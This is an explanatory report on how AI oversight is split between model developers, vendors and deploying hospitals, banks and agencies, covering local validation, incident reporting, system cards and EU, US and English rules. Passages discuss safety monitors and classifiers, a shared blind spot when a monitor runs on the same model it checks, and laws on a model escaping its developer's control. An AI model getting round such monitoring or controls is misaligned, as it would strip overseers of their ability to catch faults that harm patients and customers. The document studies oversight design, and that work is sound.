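# How oversight of AI is split between the institutions that deploy it and the companies that develop it

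## The two layers of oversight and what each can see

Two groups oversee most of the artificial intelligence (AI) that hospitals, banks and government bodies use. One works for the company that built the underlying model, and the other works for the institution that uses it on patients, customers or citizens. The company's staff know the model and can watch for problems across many institutions, but they know little about any one hospital ward or bank branch. The institution's staff have that local knowledge, but they often don't know how the company trained or tested the model.

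The *developer* ("provider" in European Union law) is the company that trains a model and decides its safeguards and updates, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers' most capable products are *frontier models*, which are general-purpose and at or near the limit of current capability. They produce text and other output in reply to an instruction, or *prompt*. The *deploying institution*, or deployer, is the hospital, bank or public body that uses an AI system and answers for the result. Between developer and deployer there is often an *intermediary*, a firm such as a health-record vendor or a cloud platform that builds on the developer's model or hosts it. The developer's *central safety team* tests models before release, sets usage rules and watches for misuse. The deployer's *local review board* is the committee or risk function that approves, limits, monitors or withdraws AI tools.

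### A tool that drafts discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital wants help writing discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened during a stay and what should happen now. Each summary takes 15 to 30 minutes to write, according to Stanford University (2026). The hospital's health-record vendor sells a tool that drafts the summary from the patient's notes. The tool runs on a frontier model that the vendor accesses through a cloud platform.

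The hospital in this example is imaginary, but its arrangement is common. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested such a tool at the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. Epic supplied the tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Epic has 42% of the hospital market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*, so its choices affect many wards.

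The earliest checks happen before any hospital hears of the model. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic's safety team writes the usage policy, advises the people who train the model on how it should behave, and then tests each new version. Some tests check whether the model follows the policy on subjects such as self-harm. Others measure how much it would help someone planning a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, or whether its answers change when a question mentions a person's race or gender. Anthropic's own models grade the answers in the policy tests, people check the grading, and the company publishes results in a system card. The bias tests cover healthcare, but Anthropic describes no test of whether a discharge summary leaves out a stopped medicine. This is unsurprising, since the team mostly looks for dangers that are present wherever the model is used.

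Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any AI recommendation on diagnosis or treatment before it reaches the patient, and requires someone to tell the patient that AI was involved. These requirements do not cover internal drafting or summarization that falls short of the final recommendation. A draft summary that a doctor edits, and that only records what doctors have already decided, appears to be exempt. So if our tool ran on Claude, the hospital probably could not rely on this policy to require a review.

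When a hospital buys an AI tool, the vendor has already made decisions about how it works. In Groningen, Epic chose the model, and the hospital's researchers could not swap or configure it. Epic also wrote the standing prompt that tells the model how to compose a summary, and kept the exact wording secret. Laboratory results and vital signs reached the model only if somebody had mentioned them in a note. Some hospitals have had more control. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes how NYU Langone Health in New York tried an earlier version of the tool, for which its own team spent six weeks writing and refining a prompt. Stanford went further and built its own summary-writing agent.

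There may also be no purchase to review. In June 2026, HMH Maestro's *New AI Tools in Epic to Streamline Clinical Workflows* (2026) told hospital staff that a recent Epic update had added several AI tools, including one that drafts the account of a patient's stay. It isn't clear from the notice whether a committee reviewed the tools beforehand, though one may well have. A review process that starts with a purchase order would miss tools added this way.

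The local review board acts mainly when a tool comes up for approval. IHI, an American healthcare-improvement institute, recommends in *AI Governance* a committee that draws on clinical leadership, informatics, law, compliance, patient safety, data science, ethics and patient advocates. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes how such a committee can work. The committee keeps an inventory of every clinical AI tool. For each new tool, a deployment team submits a statement of purpose, a list of risks with proposed remedies, test results, a monitoring plan and the names of the people accountable. The team includes someone who knows the clinical workflow and someone who knows the technology. A separate governance team reviews the submission, can ask for changes, and reports to the committee. At Bryan Health, one of the paper's examples, a central workgroup decides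 which proposals need full review. Five subgroups then each apply a 12-question assessment, and the workgroup combines the answers into a single risk profile. Bryan Health was still working out its criteria for monitoring tools after launch.

That is a lot of work for a small hospital. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) found that existing frameworks tend to assume the money and expertise of a large academic health system. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* proposes a five-level scale so that smaller systems can set realistic targets.

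The test results in the submission should include *local validation*, which means testing a supplied model on the deployer's own data and in its own workflow. Groningen's validation used 292 patients discharged in one week of April 2025. For each patient, two clinicians from a pool of eight scored the doctor's summary and the machine's without knowing which was which. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both kinds of summary, but both reviewers said they would trust the doctor's text in 95.5% of cases and the machine's in 85.3%. Twenty of the machine's summaries scored two or less out of five for completeness, and nearly half of those lacked the plan for managing the patient's condition.

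The reviewers reported no invented facts, but they read without the full patient record, so a plausible invention would have been hard to catch. At NYU, the senior doctors had ten minutes with the record before judging the texts. They compared pairs of summaries that junior doctors had already spent three minutes correcting. In 52 of 200 comparisons they judged the physician's version to have fewer false statements, and in 19 they judged the reverse. Most of the differences were slight. The NYU tool also ran on older models and worked from summaries of summaries, which scrambled the order of events, so access to the record cannot explain the whole contrast. The contrast is still a good reason to ask what the reviewers in any local test were given to read. Groningen's test also switched off editing, which doctors must do in live use, so it measured the model's drafts, and the workflow was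 left for a later study.

Once the tool is live, the hospital and Anthropic monitor it for different problems. Hospital staff compare error rates with thresholds they set in advance, collect complaints, and check that doctors are using the tool as intended. Anthropic's team runs classifiers, which are versions of its model that scan traffic for policy breaches, and looks for suspicious patterns across accounts. The team can steer or block a reply and suspend a customer. Anthropic's monitoring is unlikely to catch a polite, lawful draft that gives the wrong dose.

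When something goes wrong, the hospital usually has to notice it first. Duke Health, another example in Joyce and colleagues, has added an AI flag to its ordinary patient-safety reports. When a report is flagged, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the tool's named owners in the investigation. But the flag depends on someone suspecting that AI was involved, and a family doctor who receives a summary with a drug missing may have no reason to suspect software.

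After a hospital approves a tool, the developer may release a new model, and the vendor decides when to move the tool onto it. The hospital then has test results only for the old model. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to require notice of version changes that could affect safety, and to consider a new review when those changes occur. The developer can cut off access, the vendor can drop the feature, and the hospital can turn it off. In each case, only the hospital can make sure that its doctors are ready to write summaries by hand immediately.

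### Review boards in banks and public bodies

Banks do comparable work under the name *model risk management*, which involves inventorying, validating, monitoring and challenging the models they rely on. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank ranks each model by its purpose and how much business depends on it, normally validates it before first use, and then compares its outputs with actual outcomes. The central idea is "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed. The principles also cover purchased models, even when the vendor withholds code or data. They suit a credit-scoring model better than a drafting tool, and the agencies excluded generative AI from this guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a companion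 bulletin from the US national-bank regulator, announces a forthcoming request for information on the subject.

Government review boards can offer expertise that a single agency might lack, but they often have no power to stop a deployment. The Australian government's AI Review Committee, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced in June, consists of six senior officials. They give non-binding advice on AI uses that an agency still rates as high-risk after taking precautions, and on others that it finds especially sensitive or novel. They also review serious incidents, but only after the agency has finished its own response. In New South Wales, agencies must refer high-risk systems to a panel of outside experts and public servants but keep the final decision, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. Apolitical adds that these agencies must repeat their risk assessment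 whenever a system's features, data or purpose change.

### What each side can see

The table sets out the usual position for a bought tool like the one in the example. Contracts can shift several of the entries.

| | Developer | Vendor (intermediary) | Hospital (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Safety test results | In full | Published results, plus its own tests of the tool | Published results, plus what the vendor shares |
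| Prompts and outputs | Automated checks; storage and human reading depend on the contract | Knows the standing prompt; access to patient text depends on the contract | Patient notes and finished drafts, but often not the standing prompt |
| Patient or customer outcomes | No | Only what hospitals report | Yes, if it tracks them |
| Workflow | No | The software's design, but few local habits | Yes |
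| Other customers' incidents | Misuse patterns across accounts | Complaints from other hospitals | Only through user groups, shared networks or publications |
| Coming updates | Decides on new models | Decides when the tool changes model | Depends on notice from the vendor |

The row on prompts and outputs is the least settled. Under *zero data retention*, a contract term by which the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs, the developer's staff cannot review them later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the safety checks compatible with that term had examined each interaction separately, while some serious risks show up only across several. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offers a different compromise, in which logs can stay in the customer's own cloud, Anthropic's software scans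 them, and warnings go to the customer's staff. Intermediaries further limit what the developer can see. Anthropic lets businesses that build on its model choose whether to pass along coded user identities, so a developer may see only one vendor's account when hundreds of hospitals are using the model through it.

### Gaps, blind spots and missing information

A *coverage gap* is a risk that neither layer checks, often because each assumes the other does. Omissions from the drafts could easily become one. The developer's rule on human review exempts internal drafting, and Joyce and colleagues note that many documentation tools fall outside the authority of the US Food and Drug Administration. If the hospital's committee then approves the tool as office software without checking it, trusting that the vendor has tested it, nobody may have measured how often a draft leaves out a medicine that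 was stopped. IHI urges committees to include documentation software in their remit, which suggests that some do not.

A *shared blind spot* is a fault that both layers look for and both miss for the same reason. Suppose the developer uses its own model to grade test summaries for accuracy, and the hospital monitors live drafts with a second AI tool that runs on the same model. If that model misreads a certain abbreviation, the draft will be wrong and both checks will miss the error. The hospital would believe it had two independent checks, but the second would add little to the first.

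*Information asymmetry* means that one side has information that the other needs for its checks but lacks. At Groningen, Epic knew the exact prompt and the hospital did not, so when drafts came back without a management plan, the researchers could recommend refining the prompt but could not inspect its wording. The hospital, in turn, knew which 20 drafts had scored badly for completeness, while OpenAI, whose model had written them, had no access to the text.

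### Kinds of evidence

Laws, guidance and committee charters show what people are supposed to do, but the advice in them may rest on little primary research. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) found 19 governance frameworks for health systems, only six of which came out of primary studies. Contracts and published policies show what each party has promised to share, but not whether it does. Theory can show when a second check should help under certain assumptions, and experiments can test those assumptions, usually on tasks simpler than a ward round. Surveys and audits indicate how common a practice is. A test on local data measures one tool in one place, and a case report shows that a failure can happen but not how often. Much of the evidence of every kind concerns predictive models, ordinary health software or human checkers,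 and studies of language models go out of date quickly. NYU tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Groningen tested GPT-4o, all far behind the models on sale in late 2026, so the error rates in those studies are a poor guide to today's tools. Their findings about who chose the model, who held the prompt and who could read the drafts are probably less dated, because a vendor can change the model without changing any of those arrangements.

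## What laws, standards and supervisors ask of each side

England's National Health Service (NHS) has unusually explicit rules on how the firm that makes a digital tool and the organization that uses it should divide the safety work. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other bodies that deploy the product. Both are mandatory in the NHS, though many tools in use lack the full paperwork. The two standards require much the same work. Each side appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management, and keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the product could harm a patient, how likely and severe each harm would be, and what will reduce it. Each side then writes a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

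Under DCB0160, the hospital has to establish that the manufacturer met DCB0129, and it normally builds its own safety case on the manufacturer's.

Suppose an English hospital buys the discharge-summary tool. The manufacturer might record the hazard that a draft could leave out a stopped medicine, and name the doctor's review as the safeguard. The hospital then has to show that doctors on a busy ward have the time and information to do that review. If the hospital's log cites the manufacturer's testing as the reason the hazard is small, each document relies on the other, and perhaps neither adequately covers the risk of omissions.

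The standards are also written for two parties, but a tool built on a frontier model usually involves three. The vendor of the summary tool is the manufacturer. The company that trained the underlying model sells a general-purpose product, so it probably doesn't have to produce a DCB0129 safety case. The vendor must therefore argue that a model it did not train is safe. It can test the model's outputs and limit its inputs, but its argument goes out of date whenever the model changes.

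### Guidance for US hospitals

In the United States, the nearest equivalent applies only to hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, incident reporting, bias and staff training. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and checked it for bias, and to keep monitoring the tool once it is in use.

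Playbooks and a certification followed in 2026. The certification assesses the hospital, not the product, so a well-run hospital could earn it while using a mediocre tool. Another hospital considering the same tool would learn little about it from the certificate. A vendor's duty to answer a hospital's questions comes mostly from their contract, apart from federal transparency rules for health-record software.

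The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to independent bodies such as patient safety organizations. Hospitals could then learn from each other's incidents, but the reports are not guaranteed to reach the company that developed the model involved.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has tried to divide the work more evenly. Its autumn 2026 brief assigns duties to physicians, developers and health organizations. In its 2019 policy, the AMA argued that developers of autonomous clinical AI are in the best position to manage liability for system failures and must accept it. Neither document binds developers. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in who is held liable, but its argument is reasonable for faults that only the developer could have found. The argument is weaker for a drafting tool, because a doctor reads and signs the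 result.

### What US supervisors ask of banks

US banks have a longer tradition of checking models they did not build. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued revised guidance that replaced a 2011 letter. The guidance recommends that a bank understand a model's design, development data and performance even when the vendor withholds code or data. The bank can validate the model itself or hire an outsider to do it. If it cannot examine the theory behind a model, it can compare the model with others.

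Checking outputs against outcomes works reasonably well for a credit score. The bank records which borrowers the model rated as safe and counts how many later default. If too many do, the bank can adjust the score or drop the model without seeing the code. A tool that drafts replies to customers makes no forecast to check against outcomes, so somebody has to read the drafts and decide what counts as a mistake.

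The guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The footnote that excludes generative AI also excludes *agentic AI*, meaning systems that take actions as well as produce text. It excludes these systems because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and lets each bank choose suitable controls under its own risk practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

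The guidance advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods, because one fault could affect all of them at once. This advice would be especially useful for frontier models. A bank may run its fraud alerts, customer service and compliance searches on a single developer's model, perhaps through three different vendors. These tools expose the bank to this combined risk, but the guidance does not cover them.

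The OCC announced a request for information on AI in April but does not appear to have published it by early December. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach from the banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

The OCC has since issued its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (November 4, 2026), for examining how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and fraud detection. It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance excludes. The title reflects a presidential order from the autumn of 2026, after which some federal documents replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to the OCC, the new term refers to the technologies that the old one covered, along with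 their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It therefore includes systems such as a bank's customer-service chatbot.

Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, with the system's technical sophistication mattering less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The comparison makes sense for money that leaves the bank, but it is less reassuring about drafting in general, since a draft can shape a decision even when a person signs it.

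The framework has sixteen components, one of which deals with vendors. The OCC groups that component with testing, documentation and internal audit under "assurance", which means evidence that controls continue to work. It fits there because a bank that relies on a supplier's controls needs evidence that they still work after the contract is signed. Other components are also relevant to suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may reassess a use of AI after a material change, and may adapt the scope and frequency of its checks when it relies on third-party or continuously updated models. The bank may also revisit privacy when the model or the provider changes. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

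The framework sets no expectations for banks, and banks need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it closely because it shows what an examiner might ask. Nothing in it requires a model developer to help banks answer those questions.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top US regulators are asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they use Chinese technology and whether they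 can control increasingly autonomous systems. That report relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the published documents. Banks may well have to explain their AI controls to examiners before any federal guidance defines good controls.

### When the supplier won't share

The general rules on suppliers matter more to banks now that the model guidance leaves out frontier systems. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) is still in place, but the agencies proposed a replacement in September 2026. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives December 16 as the new comment deadline.

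Under the banking agencies' proposed guidance on third-party risk, banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A bank could decide that other factors make up for a financial-technology partner's short track record, refusal of visits, or inability to share certain information the bank requests. Examiners would give weight to the bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk.

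This reflects what suppliers will realistically agree to, and it could stop banks from rejecting a good product over a missing form. But a bank could also accept responsibility for a system knowing that it will never see some of the evidence. The proposal would drop the 2023 guidance's lists of things to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring suppliers. That might hurt small banks more than large ones, which have lawyers who know what to ask for.

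The proposal would also relax record-keeping. Under the 2023 guidance, a bank should keep an inventory of all its third-party relationships. The new text says an inventory may be useful, and lets banks choose not to keep extensive records of low-risk relationships such as clerical support. A bank could class an AI assistant that summarizes documents as clerical support when it buys it, and staff might later use it to help decide on loans. If the bank never listed the supplier, its risk staff may not know whom to ask when the model changes.

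In an appeal decision from late 2024, the OCC upheld examiners' criticism of a bank's oversight of its credit card operations. The bank had left several suppliers off its vendor lists and key servicing functions out of its audit plan. The OCC found that outsourcing did not absolve the bank of its responsibilities. The case concerned ordinary outsourcing, but it shows how supervisors apply that principle. The OCC also judged the bank against the 2023 guidance, which shows that non-binding guidance can have consequences. Under the new proposal, departing from the guidance could not by itself justify supervisory action.

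Banks have complained that the principle ignores how little power they have over some suppliers. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), trade groups urged regulators to take account of bargaining power and to clarify that banks need not directly manage their suppliers' suppliers ("Nth parties"). A frontier developer is often an Nth party, because the bank's contract is with a software vendor. The trade groups have an interest in lighter duties, but it is hard to see how a bank could manage a company it has no contract with.

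Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports that regulators have proposed more supervision of the firms that run banks' central account systems. Regulators said these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. Supervising a supplier directly means that each bank does not have to obtain the same information itself. The proposal does not cover frontier developers as such, but the same argument would apply to a developer that many banks depend on.

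The September proposal would also let banks pool the work by relying on consortia, standard-setting organizations or outside auditors. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes the FDIC's plan for an independent body that would help certify whether bank vendors meet federal guidelines. A certifier might get documents that no single community bank could demand. But it would still have to know which version of a model it had certified, and it could not tell a bank whether the tool suits that bank's customers.

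### US government agencies

Federal agencies have firmer instructions than banks. The White House budget office issued them in April 2025 as Memorandum M-25-21. The strictest apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, keep suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in some circumstances.

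Under the memorandum, an agency without access to the code, model or data must test the system another way, such as by sending queries and observing the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. Sending queries is a real but limited check. When the vendor runs the test, the agency also has to trust that the vendor used the same version and settings that the public will get.

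A companion memorandum on procurement, M-25-22, encourages agencies to require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. Hospitals often lack this kind of term in their contracts. The federal government buys enough to ask for it, but it can still fail to agree on terms with a developer, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

### Duties along the supply chain in EU law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on several firms in the supply chain. It uses the term *provider* for both the vendor of a finished system and the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, so a tool built on a frontier model usually has two providers.

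Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that plan to build on those models. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. It should help the downstream firm understand what the model can and cannot do. The provider must keep it up to date but can protect trade secrets. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice for these models also commit to answering downstream firms' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

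These documents go to the vendor. A hospital that only uses the vendor's product has no claim to them under Article 53 and has to rely on whatever the vendor passes on. A hospital that builds its own tool on the model, as Stanford did with its summary-writing agent, would itself be a downstream provider if it were in the EU, and so would have a claim to the documents.

The EU AI Act requires more of both providers and deployers when a system is *high-risk*. This category includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, helps decide who receives public benefits or prioritizes emergency patients, as well as many medical devices that use AI. The provider must supply instructions that explain the system's accuracy, known limitations and foreseeable risks, and must design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee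 the system, monitor it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Public bodies, and banks that assess credit, must also assess how the system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the two sides. The provider of a credit-scoring system must give the bank a way to understand and override a score, and the bank must assign human oversight to trained staff. These duties may not apply to a tool that drafts discharge summaries, because it is probably not high-risk unless it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment or falls under one of the listed uses.

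Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank that starts using a general office assistant to assess loan applicants has made the system high-risk, and takes on a provider's duties of technical documentation, risk management and testing. The original provider must normally cooperate and hand over the necessary information, but not if it had clearly stated that its system was not for high-risk use. In that case, the bank would have to meet its new obligations without the original provider's help.

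Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, rarely makes a hospital or bank the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the indicative threshold for becoming one at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which few hospitals could afford. A hospital can still become the provider of the *system* it builds with the fine-tuned model, and its duties as provider depend on what the system is for.

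The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the EU AI Act on August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Most duties for high-risk systems were also originally set to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Deployers may therefore not yet be able to demand everything the Act describes.

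### Where incident reports go

The AI Act requires deployers and providers of high-risk systems to tell each other about certain problems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. The provider must investigate and report to the authorities, usually within 15 days. If it finds that the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct, disable or withdraw the system and, where applicable, tell deployers. A fault that one bank notices could therefore lead to a warning for other banks that use the system.

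The EU requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but it does not require them to tell every hospital whose software runs on those models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works in a similar way. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes its intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments. Deployers can read both documents. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

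Deployers do not receive the reports, which California exempts from its public records law. The office is due to publish anonymous, aggregated summaries each year from 2027, but these may come too late and be too general to help a hospital decide whether to switch off a tool. Some secrecy is reasonable because an attacker could learn from a detailed report how to repeat the incident. But a developer could keep the method secret and still tell affected customers which versions to stop using.

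New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. Its reports also go to the state, and it gives deployers no general right to receive them. Both laws deal with extreme dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A model that regularly leaves a medicine out of discharge summaries would almost certainly not qualify, even if hundreds of hospitals used it.

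Voluntary documents may help fill the gaps between these laws. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has a framework for dividing responsibility among the organizations that build and use AI. A hospital and a vendor have to follow it only if they write its division of duties into their contract.

### Can the deployer verify what it answers for?

Several of these rules rest on the idea that the deployer remains responsible, and there is a good case for it. A customer who is refused a loan, or a patient who gets the wrong dose, needs someone to answer for it and may never have heard of the model's developer. The deployer chose the tool and can stop using it. If deployers could pass all the blame to their suppliers, they would have less reason to choose carefully.

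An institution can be responsible for a result without being able to check what produced it. A hospital can still check how a tool performs on a sample of its own patients, whether doctors correct the tool's drafts, and how long the corrections take. It can also test whether staff could cope if the tool stopped working. A bank can do the same with its customers, and neither needs the model's code for these checks.

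Rare faults are much harder to test for. If a tool makes no errors in *n* independent, representative cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A tool with error rate *p* gets through *n* cases without an error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. The reviewers in Groningen reported no invented facts in summaries for 292 patients. Even if they would have caught every invented fact, the true rate could have been as high as about 1%. To show that fewer than one summary in 10,000 contains an invented fact, a hospital would need clinicians to check about 30,000 summaries and find none. It might have to repeat the test when the vendor changed the model.

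However many cases a deployer tests, it cannot tell from the outputs alone whether the developer trained the model on the test questions, whether another hospital has already found a dangerous fault, or whether the vendor plans to change the standing prompt next week. A contract can oblige the vendor to disclose these things, but the deployer would usually have to trust the answers unless it also had a right to audit.

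The claim that the deployer remains responsible is therefore fair for local testing, staffing and the decision to keep using a tool, but misleading about who checks the model. A rule that makes a hospital answer for a model's hidden faults could still be useful if it pushes the hospital to demand better information and the hospital has enough bargaining power to get it. The AI Act's treatment of high-risk systems is more convincing because it requires the deployer to oversee a system and the provider to explain it, whereas US bank supervisors have mostly kept only the deployer's duty.

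### Who owns each duty

The table shows how the rules assign the main duties. A duty assigned to two parties can still go unmet if each expects the other to do the work. "None" means that no rule above clearly assigns the duty in that situation, although a contract or a general duty of care might.

| Duty | Owners | Who has it, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a frontier model for catastrophic risks | One | The developer, under the AI Act for the most capable models and under SB 53 for large developers |
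| Document a general-purpose model for firms that build on it | One | The developer, under the AI Act |
| Test a high-impact system before a US federal agency uses it | One | The agency, even if the vendor withholds the model |
| Validate a bought credit-scoring model at a large US bank | One | The bank, under non-binding guidance |
| Keep a hazard log and write a safety case | Two | The manufacturer and the health organization, under the English standards |
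| Make human oversight work in a high-risk system | Two | The provider designs for it and the deployer supplies competent people, under the AI Act |
| Monitor a high-risk system in use | Two | The provider and the deployer, under the AI Act |
| Validate a generative AI tool at a US bank | None | The model guidance excludes it, and the OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks |
| Measure omissions in a US hospital's AI-drafted summaries | None | Voluntary guidance recommends monitoring by the hospital |
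| Warn all deployers of a fault in a general-purpose model | None | Frontier incident reports go to public authorities |
| Tell a hospital or bank before the model behind an ordinary office tool changes | None | The deployer has to obtain this by contract |

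## What developers and deployers tell each other

Much of what a hospital or bank needs to know about a model comes from contracts and documents that developers choose to publish. The longest of these documents is usually the *system card*, in which a developer reports on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Few hospital committees have time to read that much, so many will probably rely on a summary.

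### Reading a system card as a hospital or bank

Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's scores on 14 benchmarks and refers readers to the system card for the methods. The benchmarks cover coding, cybersecurity, scientific research, robotics and office work, among other things. None specifically tests clinical notes, credit decisions or benefit claims.

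A bank could still use some of the numbers. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, compared with 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2's score would give a bank good reason to reconsider letting the model run a process without supervision.

Most of the scores come from the model's highest effort setting, and a vendor may choose a lower one to save money. The cybersecurity and protein-design scores are for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions explains that Mythos and Fable are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is the one for general use. Anthropic also recommends a different model, Opus 5.5, for most everyday office work, so a hospital first has to find out which model its tool uses.

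Information about the safeguards may be the most useful to a hospital. Anthropic's software flags many questions about biology and cybersecurity and passes them to less capable models. Flagged biology questions usually go to Opus 5, but companies that build on the model through Anthropic's API have to set up this rerouting themselves. When Fable 5 launched in June, the API blocked flagged requests by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. More than 95% of sessions were unaffected, but that figure covers all users, and an infectious-disease ward might trigger the biology safeguards more often than most.

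When a patient goes home after treatment for anthrax, the safeguards may flag the notes. If the vendor has set up a switch to a different model, that model writes the draft, and the hospital may have no test results for it. Otherwise, the doctor may get no draft. A hospital can learn from Anthropic's documents that this might happen, but it has to ask the vendor how the tool would respond.

Anthropic sometimes revises a system card after publishing it. The first card for Fable 5 described safeguards that made the model less effective at helping people build frontier AI models. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", according to a passage quoted on Hacker News' *System Card* page. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 shows that within two days the company had changed both the description and the safeguards, so that flagged requests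 would go to an Opus model, as they did for biology. Hospitals rarely ask for this kind of help, though a bank's machine-learning team might. The episode shows that a developer can make a model worse at some tasks without users noticing, and that customers may depend on the developer to tell them.

Anthropic can hardly test every use of a general-purpose model, and the results for a drafting tool would depend partly on the vendor's prompt. But some general figures would help many deployers, such as how often the model omits an important fact when it summarizes a long file, and whether it does so more often at lower effort settings.

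### How much developers and device makers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. A company earns a point for each kind of information it discloses, on subjects such as training data, the model's risks and its use after release. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on their own models. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

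The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may come from new indicators and companies added to the index. Those additions are less likely to explain the gap between companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Those two shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

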